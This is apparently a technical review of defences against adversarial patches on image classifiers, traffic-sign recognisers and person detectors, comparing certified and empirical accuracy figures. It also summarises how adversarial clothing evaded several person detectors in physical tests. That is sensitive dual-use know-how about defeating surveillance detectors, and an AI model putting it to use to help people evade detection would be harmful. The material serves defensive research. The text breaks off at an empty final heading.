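For a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a ViT-B had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. The undefended ViT-B had 84.8% clean accuracy, so the defence lowered it by 0.9 points. With a ResNet, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, and certified accuracy was 53.0%. If the undefended ViT-B fails on every attacked picture, the defence improves overall accuracy once about 1.4% of pictures contain a patch. The same calculation gives about 18% for the smoothed ViT-B.

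The defence loses little accuracy on clean images because it classifies most of them in the first step. A mask over part of a dog rarely changes the network's answer, and when one does, the defence returns the wrong answer only if the network repeats it under all 36 second masks. This can happen when one mask completely hides a small object, such as a bird on a branch.

Certified accuracy is much lower than clean accuracy because it requires the correct answer under every pair of masks. Two of these masks can hide 16% of the image, four times as much as two patches would. Using more masks would allow smaller ones, but each additional mask requires another run of the network.

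The number of masks affects certified accuracy far more than clean accuracy. On 5,000 test pictures, the version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per picture and had 83.8% clean and 62.2% certified accuracy. The fastest version took 79 milliseconds per picture and had 82.7% clean and 44.3% certified accuracy. When there are fewer masks, each must be larger. With only two per side, for example, each mask must be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture.

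### Computation and the three-way trade-off

PatchCleanser runs the network once for each of 36 masks and stops if all the answers agree. Each mask that gives a different answer can require up to 36 more runs, for a maximum of 1,296 in total. An attacker who causes disagreement can therefore slow the system down even if the final answer is right. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant whose maximum number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

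In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues estimate that many certified defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. They describe a three-way trade-off between certified accuracy, clean accuracy and speed. On one workstation graphics card, an undefended ViT-B processed 191.7 images per second, while PatchCleanser processed 2.1. The networks were trained only on the standard ImageNet images, without the larger collection used in the PatchCleanser paper. PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, from 83.7% to 82.5%.

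Even this comparison may understate the loss of clean accuracy. Someone able to use 90 times the computation could instead run a much larger undefended network, which would probably be more accurate than the ViT-B.

PatchCURE saves time by applying the masks inside the network. It splits the ViT-B's 12 attention layers into two parts. In the first, each token exchanges information only with others in a small group, so a patch can corrupt only a few groups. In the second, all tokens can exchange information. PatchCURE runs the first part once per image, then masks groups of features instead of pixels and runs the second part once for each mask. Masking features wouldn't work after ordinary attention layers, because the patch could already have affected every token.

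If all 12 layers are in the first part, only a small final classification step has to run repeatedly. With groups that form vertical bands 32 pixels wide, this version processed 189.9 pictures per second, almost as many as the undefended network, with 78.3% clean and 44.2% certified accuracy. If all the layers are in the second part and the masks follow square blocks instead of bands, PatchCURE is nearly the same as PatchCleanser. This version processed 2.0 pictures per second, with 82.5% clean and 61.6% certified accuracy.

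The fast version lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points. An undefended network with the same bands had 79.4% accuracy, so 4.3 of those points came from restricting the exchange of information and only 1.1 from the masking. PatchGuard's small receptive fields lowered accuracy in the same way, although a band as tall as the image covers much more of it than a 17-pixel square does.

PatchCURE can recover most of this clean accuracy without slowing the model as much as PatchCleanser does. With the split after the sixth layer, it processed 34.4 pictures per second and had 81.8% clean accuracy. But its certified accuracy rose only to 47.5%, and never exceeded 47.8% with 32-pixel bands. A 32-pixel patch can straddle two of the seven bands, so each mask must hide at least two bands, and a pair of masks can hide more than half the picture. With 16-pixel bands and all the layers in the second part, certified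 accuracy reached 53.8% at 8.3 pictures per second. Raising it above 60% required smaller, square masks and about 17 times as much computation as splitting after the sixth layer did.

The better choice therefore depends on the time available and the share of pictures attacked. If the undefended model fails on every attacked picture, the fast version makes fewer errors than it only when more than about 11% of pictures are attacked, and the slow version only when more than about 2% are.

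### CertMask's single round

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher certified accuracy from one round of masking. With a ViT-B and a 2% patch, it reports 84.5% clean accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network, and 75.5% certified accuracy. If the guarantee held, the method would improve on PatchCleanser in both clean and certified accuracy.

CertMask's masks cover every possible patch position six times. If the classifier gives the same answer under every mask, CertMask returns that answer. If the answers differ and one class appears exactly six times, it returns that class, assuming that those answers come from the six masks that hide the patch. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer.

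The paper's four theorems establish how many masks are needed to cover every position. They do not prove that the decision rule returns the correct label, and an attacker could in principle defeat the rule. Suppose six masks hide a patch on a photograph of a dog, and the classifier predicts "dog" for each of those masked images. The patch remains at least partly visible under all the other masks, so the attacker may be able to influence those predictions. If six of them are "toaster", two classes have exactly six votes.

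A photograph of a toaster with a patch somewhere else could produce the same list of answers, with the "toaster" votes now coming from the masks that hide the patch. No rule for counting these votes can be right in both cases, so PatchCleanser adds second masks to tell them apart.

CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not a certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for *Minority Reports*, an earlier defence that checks single masks and guarantees only to detect an attack, not to recover the correct label. CertMask's figure may reflect a similarly weak guarantee.

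Nor does a single round necessarily save time. Lyu and colleagues used masks 48 pixels wide against a 32-pixel patch, which leaves a margin of only 16 pixels. Their formula then gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{16} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{16} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

masks per picture. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs for most clean pictures and at most 1,296. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that their cost grows in proportion to the number of masks while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square, but their set contains over 30 times as many masks. They report no running times.

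### MRCert and pictures that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's check is designed for clean test pictures with known labels. A deployed system has no label and can't be sure that a picture is clean. It could use the network's own answer as the label and certify the picture if every pair of masks leaves that answer unchanged, but *MRCert* proves that this fails for successful attacks on pictures that would otherwise pass. The mask that hides the patch changes the answer back, so the answers disagree. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label but can't certify it.

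MRCert uses up to four masks at once. If every pair of masks leaves the network's answer unchanged, it returns that answer. Otherwise it looks for a mask after which adding any two more doesn't change the answer, which suggests that this mask has hidden a single patch. If adding any three more doesn't change the answer, MRCert also issues a certificate. It tests a third additional mask because the certificate must hold even if someone adds another patch to the picture.

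For a 32-pixel patch, MRCert classified 81.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 39.5% with the correct label. PatchCURE, using the same network, achieved 81.4% and 53.4%. MRCert's stricter test therefore lowered certified accuracy by about 14 percentage points but left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Only 15.6% of images were also guaranteed to receive a correct certificate after an attack, because this requires the correct answer under every combination of four masks.

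The network in this test divides the picture into 14 vertical strips. A 32-pixel patch can touch three of them, so four masks, each covering three strips, can hide 12 of the 14. For a 16-pixel patch, which touches at most two strips, certified accuracy was 57.8%, and 38.7% of images were certain to receive a correct certificate after an attack.

An actual attack on 500 images showed the same trade-off. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert classified 49.0% of the patched images correctly and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly but certified none. The attack targeted the underlying network and did not account for the masking, so both accuracy figures are probably too high.

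### The defences compared

The table lists the main results on ImageNet. The undefended model is an ordinary ResNet-50 for the first two rows and a ViT-B for the others. The figure for MRCert's undefended model comes from the PatchCURE tests, which used the same pretrained weights.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, undefended (%) | Clean accuracy, defended (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Patch, share of picture | Model evaluations per picture |
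|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 76.1 | 44.6 | 13.9 | 2% | 299 |
| PatchGuard | 76.1 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 2% | 1 |
| Smoothed ViT-B | 81.8 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 2% | 224, each on a few tokens |
| PatchCleanser | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1 | 2% | 36 to 1,296 |
| PatchCURE, fast | 83.7 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 2% | 1, plus a small final step per mask |
| PatchCURE, slow | 83.7 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2% | 1 for each mask or pair of masks |
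| CertMask | 84.8 | 84.5 | 75.5 (decision rule unproved) | 2% | 1,176 |
| MRCert | 83.7 | 81.3 | 39.5 | 2% | first half once, second half for each combination of up to four masks |
| MRCert | 83.7 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 0.5% | as above |

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Among the defences with a complete proof, PatchCleanser and the slow version of PatchCURE lose the least clean accuracy, but both run a full network dozens of times per image.

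### Larger patches and several patches

Every certificate in the table assumes a single patch of limited size. If the real patch is larger than the defender expected, the masks may not cover it and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size does much less harm. When Xiang and colleagues set PatchCleanser's masks for a patch with four times the actual area, clean accuracy hardly changed, although certified accuracy fell.

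Certified accuracy falls as the patch gets larger. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of pictures against a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% against a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the picture. Clean accuracy was still above 80% in the second case. The relevant size of a physical sticker is its share of the picture, which grows as the camera approaches unless the system crops and rescales the object.

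The patch's shape also matters. An irregular or tilted sticker is covered if it fits inside the assumed square, but a long strip of the same area may not fit. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the picture's pixels, PatchCleanser needs masks of six different shapes. On 500 pictures, certified accuracy with these masks was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with the larger set, at 85.4% against 84.2%, probably because a wrong answer had to stay the same under more second masks, but the difference is only six pictures.

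Against two patches, PatchCleanser must try every pair of masks in its first step, and it can certify a picture only if the classifier answers correctly under every combination of four masks. Its certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches and 63.2% against a single 2% patch, measured on the same number of pictures. In the *MRCert* experiments, PatchCURE certified no pictures against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels. Each patch can touch four of the 14 strips, so each mask must cover four strips, and four masks together can hide the whole picture.

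A certificate computed on an already patched picture can also mislead, because a stable answer is not necessarily a correct one.

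## Certified traffic-sign recognition when a patch can hide the symbol

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the network recognizes it under every pair of masks. Many ImageNet photographs pass this test, but a speed-limit sign can lose its digits under a single mask. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and colleagues applied the defence to German signs. It certified 1.7% of test images for one network and 4.8% for another with ordinary training. Training on partly covered signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but the defended networks were about 5 percentage points less accurate on clean signs than the undefended ones.

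### Central masks and the 666 predictions

Saxena and colleagues trained the smaller network, which has 0.73 million parameters, from scratch on 32 × 32 pixel images. The larger one, a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, started from ImageNet weights and used 128 × 128 pixel images. The patch covers 2.4% of the image, which is 5 × 5 pixels in the smaller images. The 36 masks form a six-by-six grid, and each measures 9 × 9 pixels in the smaller images.

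Counting single masks as well as pairs, the number of correct answers needed for a certificate is

$$\binom{36}{2} + 36 = 630 + 36 = 666$$

An image can't be certified if even one of the 666 predictions is wrong. If a network were right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 51% of images would be certified, since 0.999^666 ≈ 0.51.

On signs, masks near the centre cause the most errors. The smaller, ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 50–59% under each of four central masks, so the worst of them alone limits certified accuracy to about 41%. At least one of the four appears in 138 of the 666 predictions, often with a second mask that hides more of the sign. PatchCleanser certified only 34 of the 2,000 test images, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

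It also certified very few of the other 1,349 images. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), which introduced this version of the German sign benchmark (GTSRB), offers a likely reason. Most of the classifiers it compared tended to mistake one speed limit for another and one warning sign for another. The classifiers recognized the general shape but not the number or icon, which a central mask hides.

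If the network misreads a sign when a mask covers its centre, the defence also loses its guarantee against a sticker in a corner. Suppose the network predicts "50" whenever a central mask covers the 3 on a "30" sign. The mask that hides the sticker gives "30", but adding the central mask changes the prediction to "50", so the defence rejects "30". When the defence applies the central mask first, the attacker may be able to design the sticker so that the network predicts "50" under every second mask. The defence would then accept "50".

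*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends PatchCleanser to networks that list several objects in one picture, and it checks each patch position separately. A position is safe if the network answers correctly when the mask covering it is combined with each mask in the set. Checking positions separately wouldn't help most signs with a weak centre, because every check includes the central masks.

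### Training on the defence's own masks

Mask-aware training teaches the network to recognize signs under the masks that PatchCleanser will use:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\sim\pi}\; L(\theta,\; x\odot m_i\odot m_j,\; y)$$

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are two masks, and π is the rule for drawing them. The method draws one mask at random from all 36. It draws the second from the 16 interior masks half the time and from all 36 otherwise, so the second mask is interior about 72% of the time. It then blanks out both areas and trains the network to give the correct label. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't need to compute an attack.

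PatchCleanser's proof holds for any network, so retraining doesn't weaken it. The table gives the results on the 2,000 test images.

| Network | Training | Double masking | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under a digital patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | ordinary | no | 97.9 | – | 76.1 |
| Smaller | ordinary | yes | 93.8 | 1.7 | 72.8 |
| Smaller | mask-aware | no | 97.3 | – | 70.0 |
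| Smaller | mask-aware | yes | 93.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | no | 99.2 | – | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | yes | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | mask-aware | no | 97.9 | – | 80.7 |
| ResNet-50 | mask-aware | yes | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

With ordinary training, double masking lowered accuracy even on attacked signs, because the networks misread masked signs so often. Neither network gained much protection without both the new training and double masking.

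Saxena and colleagues trained each network once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. The benchmark's 12,630 test images also show only 421 physical signs, because Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images of each sign as a car drove past it. If images of the same sign tend to pass or fail together, the margin of error around 60.0% could be nearly 5 points instead of 2. Even that is much smaller than the rise from 4.8%.

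### Clean cost against the undefended network

Saxena and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for the smaller network. Both figures compare mask-aware with ordinary training when double masking is already in use. Measured against the undefended network, the losses are larger:

$$\text{ResNet-50: } 99.2 - 93.7 = 5.5 \qquad\qquad \text{smaller network: } 97.9 - 93.2 = 4.7$$

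For ResNet-50, adding double masking to the ordinary network loses 3.1 points, and changing the training loses another 2.4. For the smaller network, the two steps lose 4.1 and 0.6 points.

The reported figures are suitable for judging the training method, but their baseline is a defence that has already lost several points of clean accuracy and certifies almost nothing, so nobody would have a reason to install it. For someone deciding whether to protect an ordinary ResNet-50, the relevant loss is the full 5.5 points of clean accuracy, which raises the error rate on clean signs from 0.8% to 6.3%. PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point.

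One likely reason for the larger loss is that a mask can hide a digit as completely as it hides a small object on ImageNet. If the network predicts "50" whenever a mask covers the 3 on a clean "30" sign, the defence may return "50". Mask-aware training might make such predictions more consistent, which would explain why double masking lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 4.2 points after mask-aware training but only 3.1 after ordinary training. Saxena and colleagues do not say which clean signs the defence misclassified, so this remains a hypothesis.

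### Attack strength and the break-even rate

Under the digital patch, the defended ResNet-50 was 9.1 points more accurate than the undefended one. The break-even attack rate is therefore 5.5/(5.5 + 9.1), or about 38%. For the smaller network it is about 49%.

These rates are unreliable because the attack was weak. It optimized each patch for 100 steps at one random position and was not designed to defeat the double masking. Under this attack, the undefended networks still classified about three-quarters of the signs correctly. Rao and colleagues' attack, which used a larger patch and searched for a harmful position, fooled an ordinary sign network 98.8% of the time.

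If we assume, more cautiously, that the undefended ResNet-50 fails on every attacked sign and the defended one gets only the certified 60.0% right, the break-even rate is 5.5/(5.5 + 60.0), or about 8%. If an error under attack also does ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the break-even rate falls to about 0.9%.

Xiang and colleagues show that a modestly stronger attack can lower PatchCleanser's measured accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the defence classified 77.2% correctly against an attack with 100 steps at one random position, and 69.9% against an attack with 200 steps and ten positions. Its certified accuracy was 63.6%. Both attacks were designed without considering the defence, so one designed against it might lower accuracy further.

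All the patches on signs were digital too. The certificate holds for any pixel values inside the patch, so lighting and printing errors that affect only the sticker can't invalidate it, provided the sticker is small enough. GTSRB images leave a margin of about 10% around the sign, so the permitted patch is roughly a fifth as wide as the sign, or about 11 cm on a sign 60 cm across. The two paper bars that fooled networks on a real speed-limit sign covered about 19% of the sign, far more than this certificate allows.

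### Earlier training on covered images

Xiang and colleagues had already trained PatchCleanser's networks with Cutout by default, blanking out two large squares at random positions in each training image. Saxena and colleagues mention this, but the networks in their "original PatchCleanser" baseline had no such training.

The omission makes their improvement hard to interpret. On SVHN's house numbers, with the same 5 × 5 patch on 32 × 32 images, Xiang and colleagues raised the share of images certified from 0.9% to 65.3% by training a ResNet with Cutout. An existing method had already produced a larger gain on a related task. The sign experiment shows that training on covered images helps, but not that mask-aware training works better than Cutout.

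In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for more useful masks to train on. Their method, Greedy Cutout, tries every mask on a training image and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. With that mask in place, it tries the others and again keeps the one that gives the highest loss. The network then trains on the image with both masks. For 36 masks, this takes 71 extra runs of the network per image, compared with 666 for testing every combination.

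The table shows their certified accuracy for a ResNet with 36 masks and a 2.4% patch.

| Areas covered during training | Extra runs per training image | CIFAR-10 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large squares at random positions (Cutout) | 0 | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| Random pair of the defence's masks | 0 | 73.8 | 50.4 |
| Greedy Cutout | 71 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Worst of all 666 combinations | 666 | 85.1 | 69.3 |

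Training on random pairs of the defence's masks, which resembles mask-aware training without its preference for the centre, gave the lowest certified accuracy on both datasets. The preference for the centre may make up some of the difference on signs, where the worst masks are usually central. Greedy Cutout would find those masks without a built-in preference, so it is the obvious method to try next. The comparison should use the same code for every method, because Saha and colleagues certified 55.5% of SVHN images with Cutout, while Xiang and colleagues certified 65.3% with the same type of network.

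Better training on covered images doesn't always lower clean accuracy. On SVHN, a faster version of Greedy Cutout had 95.3% clean accuracy with the defence running, compared with 95.2% for Cutout. For a ViT-B on ImageNet with a 3% patch, the faster version lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0% but raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3%.

In Jacob and colleagues' tests on everyday scenes with several objects, Greedy Cutout reduced the loss of clean average precision from 7.7 points to 6.2, with both losses measured against an undefended network with ordinary training. The network's improvement on masked images outweighed a slight loss on complete ones. On signs, however, mask-aware training lowered clean accuracy both with and without the defence.

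### What the uncertified signs show

The best sign classifier left 40% of the test images without a certificate. Some of these failures probably occur because the network hasn't learned to use what remains visible. Saxena and colleagues report that mask-aware training removed the smaller network's weakness under single central masks, so those masks must have left some useful information visible on most signs. Choosing harder masks for training may also help, since on SVHN, training on the worst masks instead of random pairs raised certified accuracy by 19 points. More data might help too, because GTSRB has about 12,600 more images that the experiment did not use for training or testing.

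In other cases, the masks may hide information that the patch could not hide. Each mask has more than three times the area of the patch, and two masks side by side can cover about two-thirds of the sign's width, so they may hide both digits. Masks of 7 × 7 pixels would reduce this problem but would require 100 positions and 5,050 predictions per certificate. Masks no larger than the patch would require 784 positions and 307,720 predictions.

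The patch alone may also hide the sign's meaning. A patch a fifth as wide as the sign probably can't cover a whole digit, but it might add the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. Training can't solve that problem, but redesigning the sign might.

We can't tell from the published totals how common each kind of failure is, because Saxena and colleagues give no certified accuracy by type of sign after mask-aware training. ResNet-50 received certificates for 1,200 images, and the test set contains 651 speed-limit signs and 1,349 other signs. The certified images could include all of the speed-limit signs or none of them, in which case the defence would still have certified no speed limits.

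A direct check would be to show people the signs under the mask pairs that made the network fail. If people can still read the sign, the network could be improved. If they can't, replacing the masks with a single square the size of the patch would show whether the patch itself could hide the symbol or only the masks did.

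## Person detectors facing adversarial patches and clothing

Protecting a person detector should reduce clean accuracy less than protecting a sign classifier, because a patch on someone's chest leaves the head, arms and legs in view, while a sticker can hide the one digit that distinguishes two speed-limit signs. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that lost only 0.8 points of average precision (AP) on clean photographs of people and did far better than an undefended one against patches and adversarial clothing. However, their clean tests covered only people, and detectors trained with other methods have lost 10 points or more across the full range of objects.

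Most of the results below use AP50, which counts a detector's box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

### Finding and erasing the patch

Many defences leave the detector unchanged and clean up the image first. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a separate network to mark the pixels that look like part of a patch. Because the marked area may be ragged, a second step fills it out to a complete patch shape before SAC removes everything inside. PatchZero also detects the patch and sets its pixels to zero. Jedi paints over areas where the pixel values are unusually unpredictable, while LGS suppresses areas where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. These defences should find little to erase in an ordinary photograph, so they should lose little clean accuracy.

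Li and colleagues tested these methods with Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO, a set of photographs with 80 types of labelled object. The patch attack, AdvPatch, pastes a square onto each person in the INRIA photographs. For the clothing attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, they rendered a 3D figure in front of 130 test backgrounds. Every attack was adaptive. The table gives AP50 for people, in percent, and its last two rows show the detectors with adversarial training.

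| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean rendered images | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| AdvOD (small perturbations) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
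| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

SAC and PatchZero lost no AP on clean photographs, but PatchZero gained only 1.2 points under the patch. Jedi gained more under the patch than any other erasure method, but lost 3.9 points on clean photographs. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6.0 against adversarial clothing.

Erasure also sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. On the rendered figures, PatchZero lost 7.0 points and NAPGuard, which trains a detector to find patches, lost 5.3. Both methods may have misclassified some of the rendered clothing as patches.

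An adaptive attacker can look for a pattern that fools the detector and that the patch finder misses. For example, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* put SAC in front of a detector trained against small perturbations and attacked the two together. AP under AdvPatch was 55.46%, the same as without SAC, which suggests that SAC erased almost none of the patches.

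### Patches that ignore the defence

The same defences look much better when the attacker doesn't know about them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built a benchmark of 94,000 images with 94 different patches. They made the patches with 13 attack methods against 11 undefended detectors, then tested 11 defences. The table compares their average results for Faster R-CNN with the results under adaptive attacks from the PBCAT experiments.

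| Defence | AP50, patches made against the undefended detector (%) | AP50, patch made against the defended detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |

The two columns come from different sets of patches, so small differences between them mean little. But LGS and NAPGuard scored highest against patches made without the defence in mind and lowest against patches designed to defeat it, so a buyer who relied on the first column would choose the wrong defence.

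Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this reversal. Attackers can evade LGS by making the patch smoother, because a patch doesn't need sharp changes between neighbouring pixels to work. Jedi targets unpredictable pixel values. Patches seem to need these more, so suppressing them also weakens the attack.

In their own adaptive tests, SAC was easy to bypass and a defence called PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's success to its large segmentation model, which makes it difficult to compute gradients for an attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker might succeed with a search that uses no gradients. PAD also takes about 32 seconds per image, compared with 44 milliseconds for SAC. In photographs of real patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them.

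Some of SAC's weakness comes from its training data. Against AdvCloak, a patch attack absent from that data, the detector's AP with SAC was 4.2%. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's more varied patches, which also did not include AdvCloak, raised the AP to 71.3%. More varied training therefore helps against unfamiliar patches, but this test was not adaptive.

Finding the patch may not be enough for a detector to find the person. In the benchmark, the defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the detectors still found fewer people when the patches were large. A large patch hides more of the person, and erasing it doesn't bring back what was underneath.

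### Clothing that defeated nine defences

Adversarial clothing makes this problem worse, because erasing the pattern would remove most of the body. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how patch size affects FNC, a defence that limits how strong signals can get inside the detector. Against an ordinary AdvPatch square, FNC kept AP above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. When they made the square 1.5 times as wide and optimized it against FNC, the defence lost its advantage. FNC still kept AP above 60% when the larger patch was optimized against the undefended detector, so a test that didn't tailor the patch to the defence would have missed the failure.

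They then optimized every pixel of a shirt and trousers on a rendered figure, without requiring the pattern to look natural or repeat. The undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% when the figure wore a random pattern and 0.03% when it wore the optimized one. For a detector trained against small perturbations, the APs were 93.7% and 6.0%.

For a physical test, they optimized one pattern against several defended detectors at once, printed it and had it made into clothes. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no sufficiently confident and accurate box around the person. It succeeded in 96.1% of frames against the undefended detector and in more than 64.8% against each of nine defended ones, including SAC, Jedi, LGS and NAPGuard, so the wearer didn't need to know which of the nine was running.

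### Training a detector with PBCAT

PBCAT changes the detector instead of the image. It combines patch training, which earlier researchers had mostly applied to classifiers, with training against small perturbations. Patch training takes more computation for detectors because one photograph can contain many objects, each of which may carry its own patch. Rao and colleagues' four-direction search takes 125 runs of the network per patch, so a photograph with patches on seven objects would need 875. PBCAT needs one run per training step, however many objects there are.

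It builds the attack as follows:

1. For each object, choose with 50% probability whether to add a patch. The unpatched objects help preserve clean accuracy.
2. Place a square at a random position inside the object's box, most often near the centre. If the patch were always in the same place, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
3. Divide the square into 8 × 8 sub-patches. Compute the average strength of the loss gradient in each and keep the 32 with the highest values, because changing those pixels should do the most harm.
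4. Add faint noise to the whole image, with no pixel changing by more than 4/255.
5. Use a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the attack and the detector's parameters, then update both. Repeat this eight times on the same images, starting each time from the previous attack.

Step 5 comes from an earlier method called FreeAT and avoids building a new attack from scratch at each training step. If M is 1 on the selected sub-patches and 0 elsewhere, the training problem is

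$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_p|\le 64/255,\;|\delta_g|\le 4/255} L\big(\theta,\;x+\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\;y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ_p is the change inside the patches, δ_g is the faint noise over the whole image, and y contains the correct boxes and labels. The patch changes are much stronger than the noise but limited to a quarter of the brightness range, whereas the patches in the tests could have any printable colour.

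The square's sides are about 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's box, compared with 0.2 times for AdvPatch, so the square has twice the area. PBCAT keeps only half of that area, so the detector trains on patches with the same total area as the test patch. The clothing in the tests covers far more of the body.

Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight consumer graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, which trains only against small perturbations.

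### The contribution of each ingredient

Li and colleagues also trained detectors without some parts of the method. The table shows AP50 under attack. The first row is AdvOD, whose training procedure PBCAT largely follows.

| Training attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
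| Random half of the sub-patches and faint noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Highest-gradient half and faint noise | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not protect the detector. Under AdvPatch, it scored slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3%. This is surprising because patch training has worked for classifiers, but the limited strength of the training patches may explain it.

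Faint noise alone worked better against clothing than any of the erasure methods, although it was designed for a different attack. Adding whole squares to the noise improved robustness to patches but reduced robustness to both kinds of clothing. Selecting sub-patches by gradient reversed that loss, perhaps because scattered fragments resemble a clothing pattern more than a solid square does.

The results are sensitive to the settings. With the chosen settings, which use 64 sub-patches and keep the top half, AP under AdvTexture was 63.3% in this comparison but 60.2% in the main one. AP fell to 50.8% with 16 sub-patches, and to 19.0% when the top 70% were kept. Settings that did best on these attacks will probably do somewhat worse on clothing made by a different method.

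Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against the unconstrained clothing from Zhang and colleagues' study, which would be a harder test. AdvTexture has to repeat across the fabric and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, but Zhang and colleagues' pattern had neither restriction. It reduced a detector trained with AdvOD's method to 6.0%, far below the 30.5% and 39.6% in the table. PBCAT's tests also predate attacks such as *AdvTiles* and *VFACamou* (2026).

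The defended detector is much harder to attack without access to it. PBCAT scored 90.9% and 86.3% under two patches made for the undefended Faster R-CNN, which scored 31.7% and 54.4%. In four videos of real adversarial clothing, PBCAT found the wearer in most frames, but the clothes were not designed to fool it.

### Why larger training patches made matters worse

Training with larger patches seems the obvious defense against adversarial clothing that covers most of the body. Li and colleagues tried this with 16 sub-patches per square.

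| Side of the square, as a share of the box diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

The middle size helped slightly against patches but hurt against clothing. With the largest size, AP fell by 15 points under AdvPatch and by half under AdvTexture. Training also converged slowly.

Li and colleagues guess that the network may have too little capacity to learn from such strong attacks, and that the patches may destroy the information that identifies the object. For example, if a person's box is twice as tall as it is wide, PBCAT's largest square is about 1.3 times as wide as the box. PBCAT then alters the half of that square where changes do the most harm, and trains the detector to detect a person there anyway. If too little evidence of the person is left, the detector may learn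 to rely on the surroundings or the patch itself.

Faint noise avoids this problem because it covers the whole body and leaves the person clearly visible. Training could also start with small patches and enlarge them gradually. A similar curriculum preserved most of the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' face classifier under small-perturbation training. The experiments with larger patches did not use such a schedule, so they don't show that large-patch training has to fail.

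They also don't show how patch size affects clean accuracy, because Li and colleagues report only AP under attack for these versions.

### PBCAT's clean cost and its baseline

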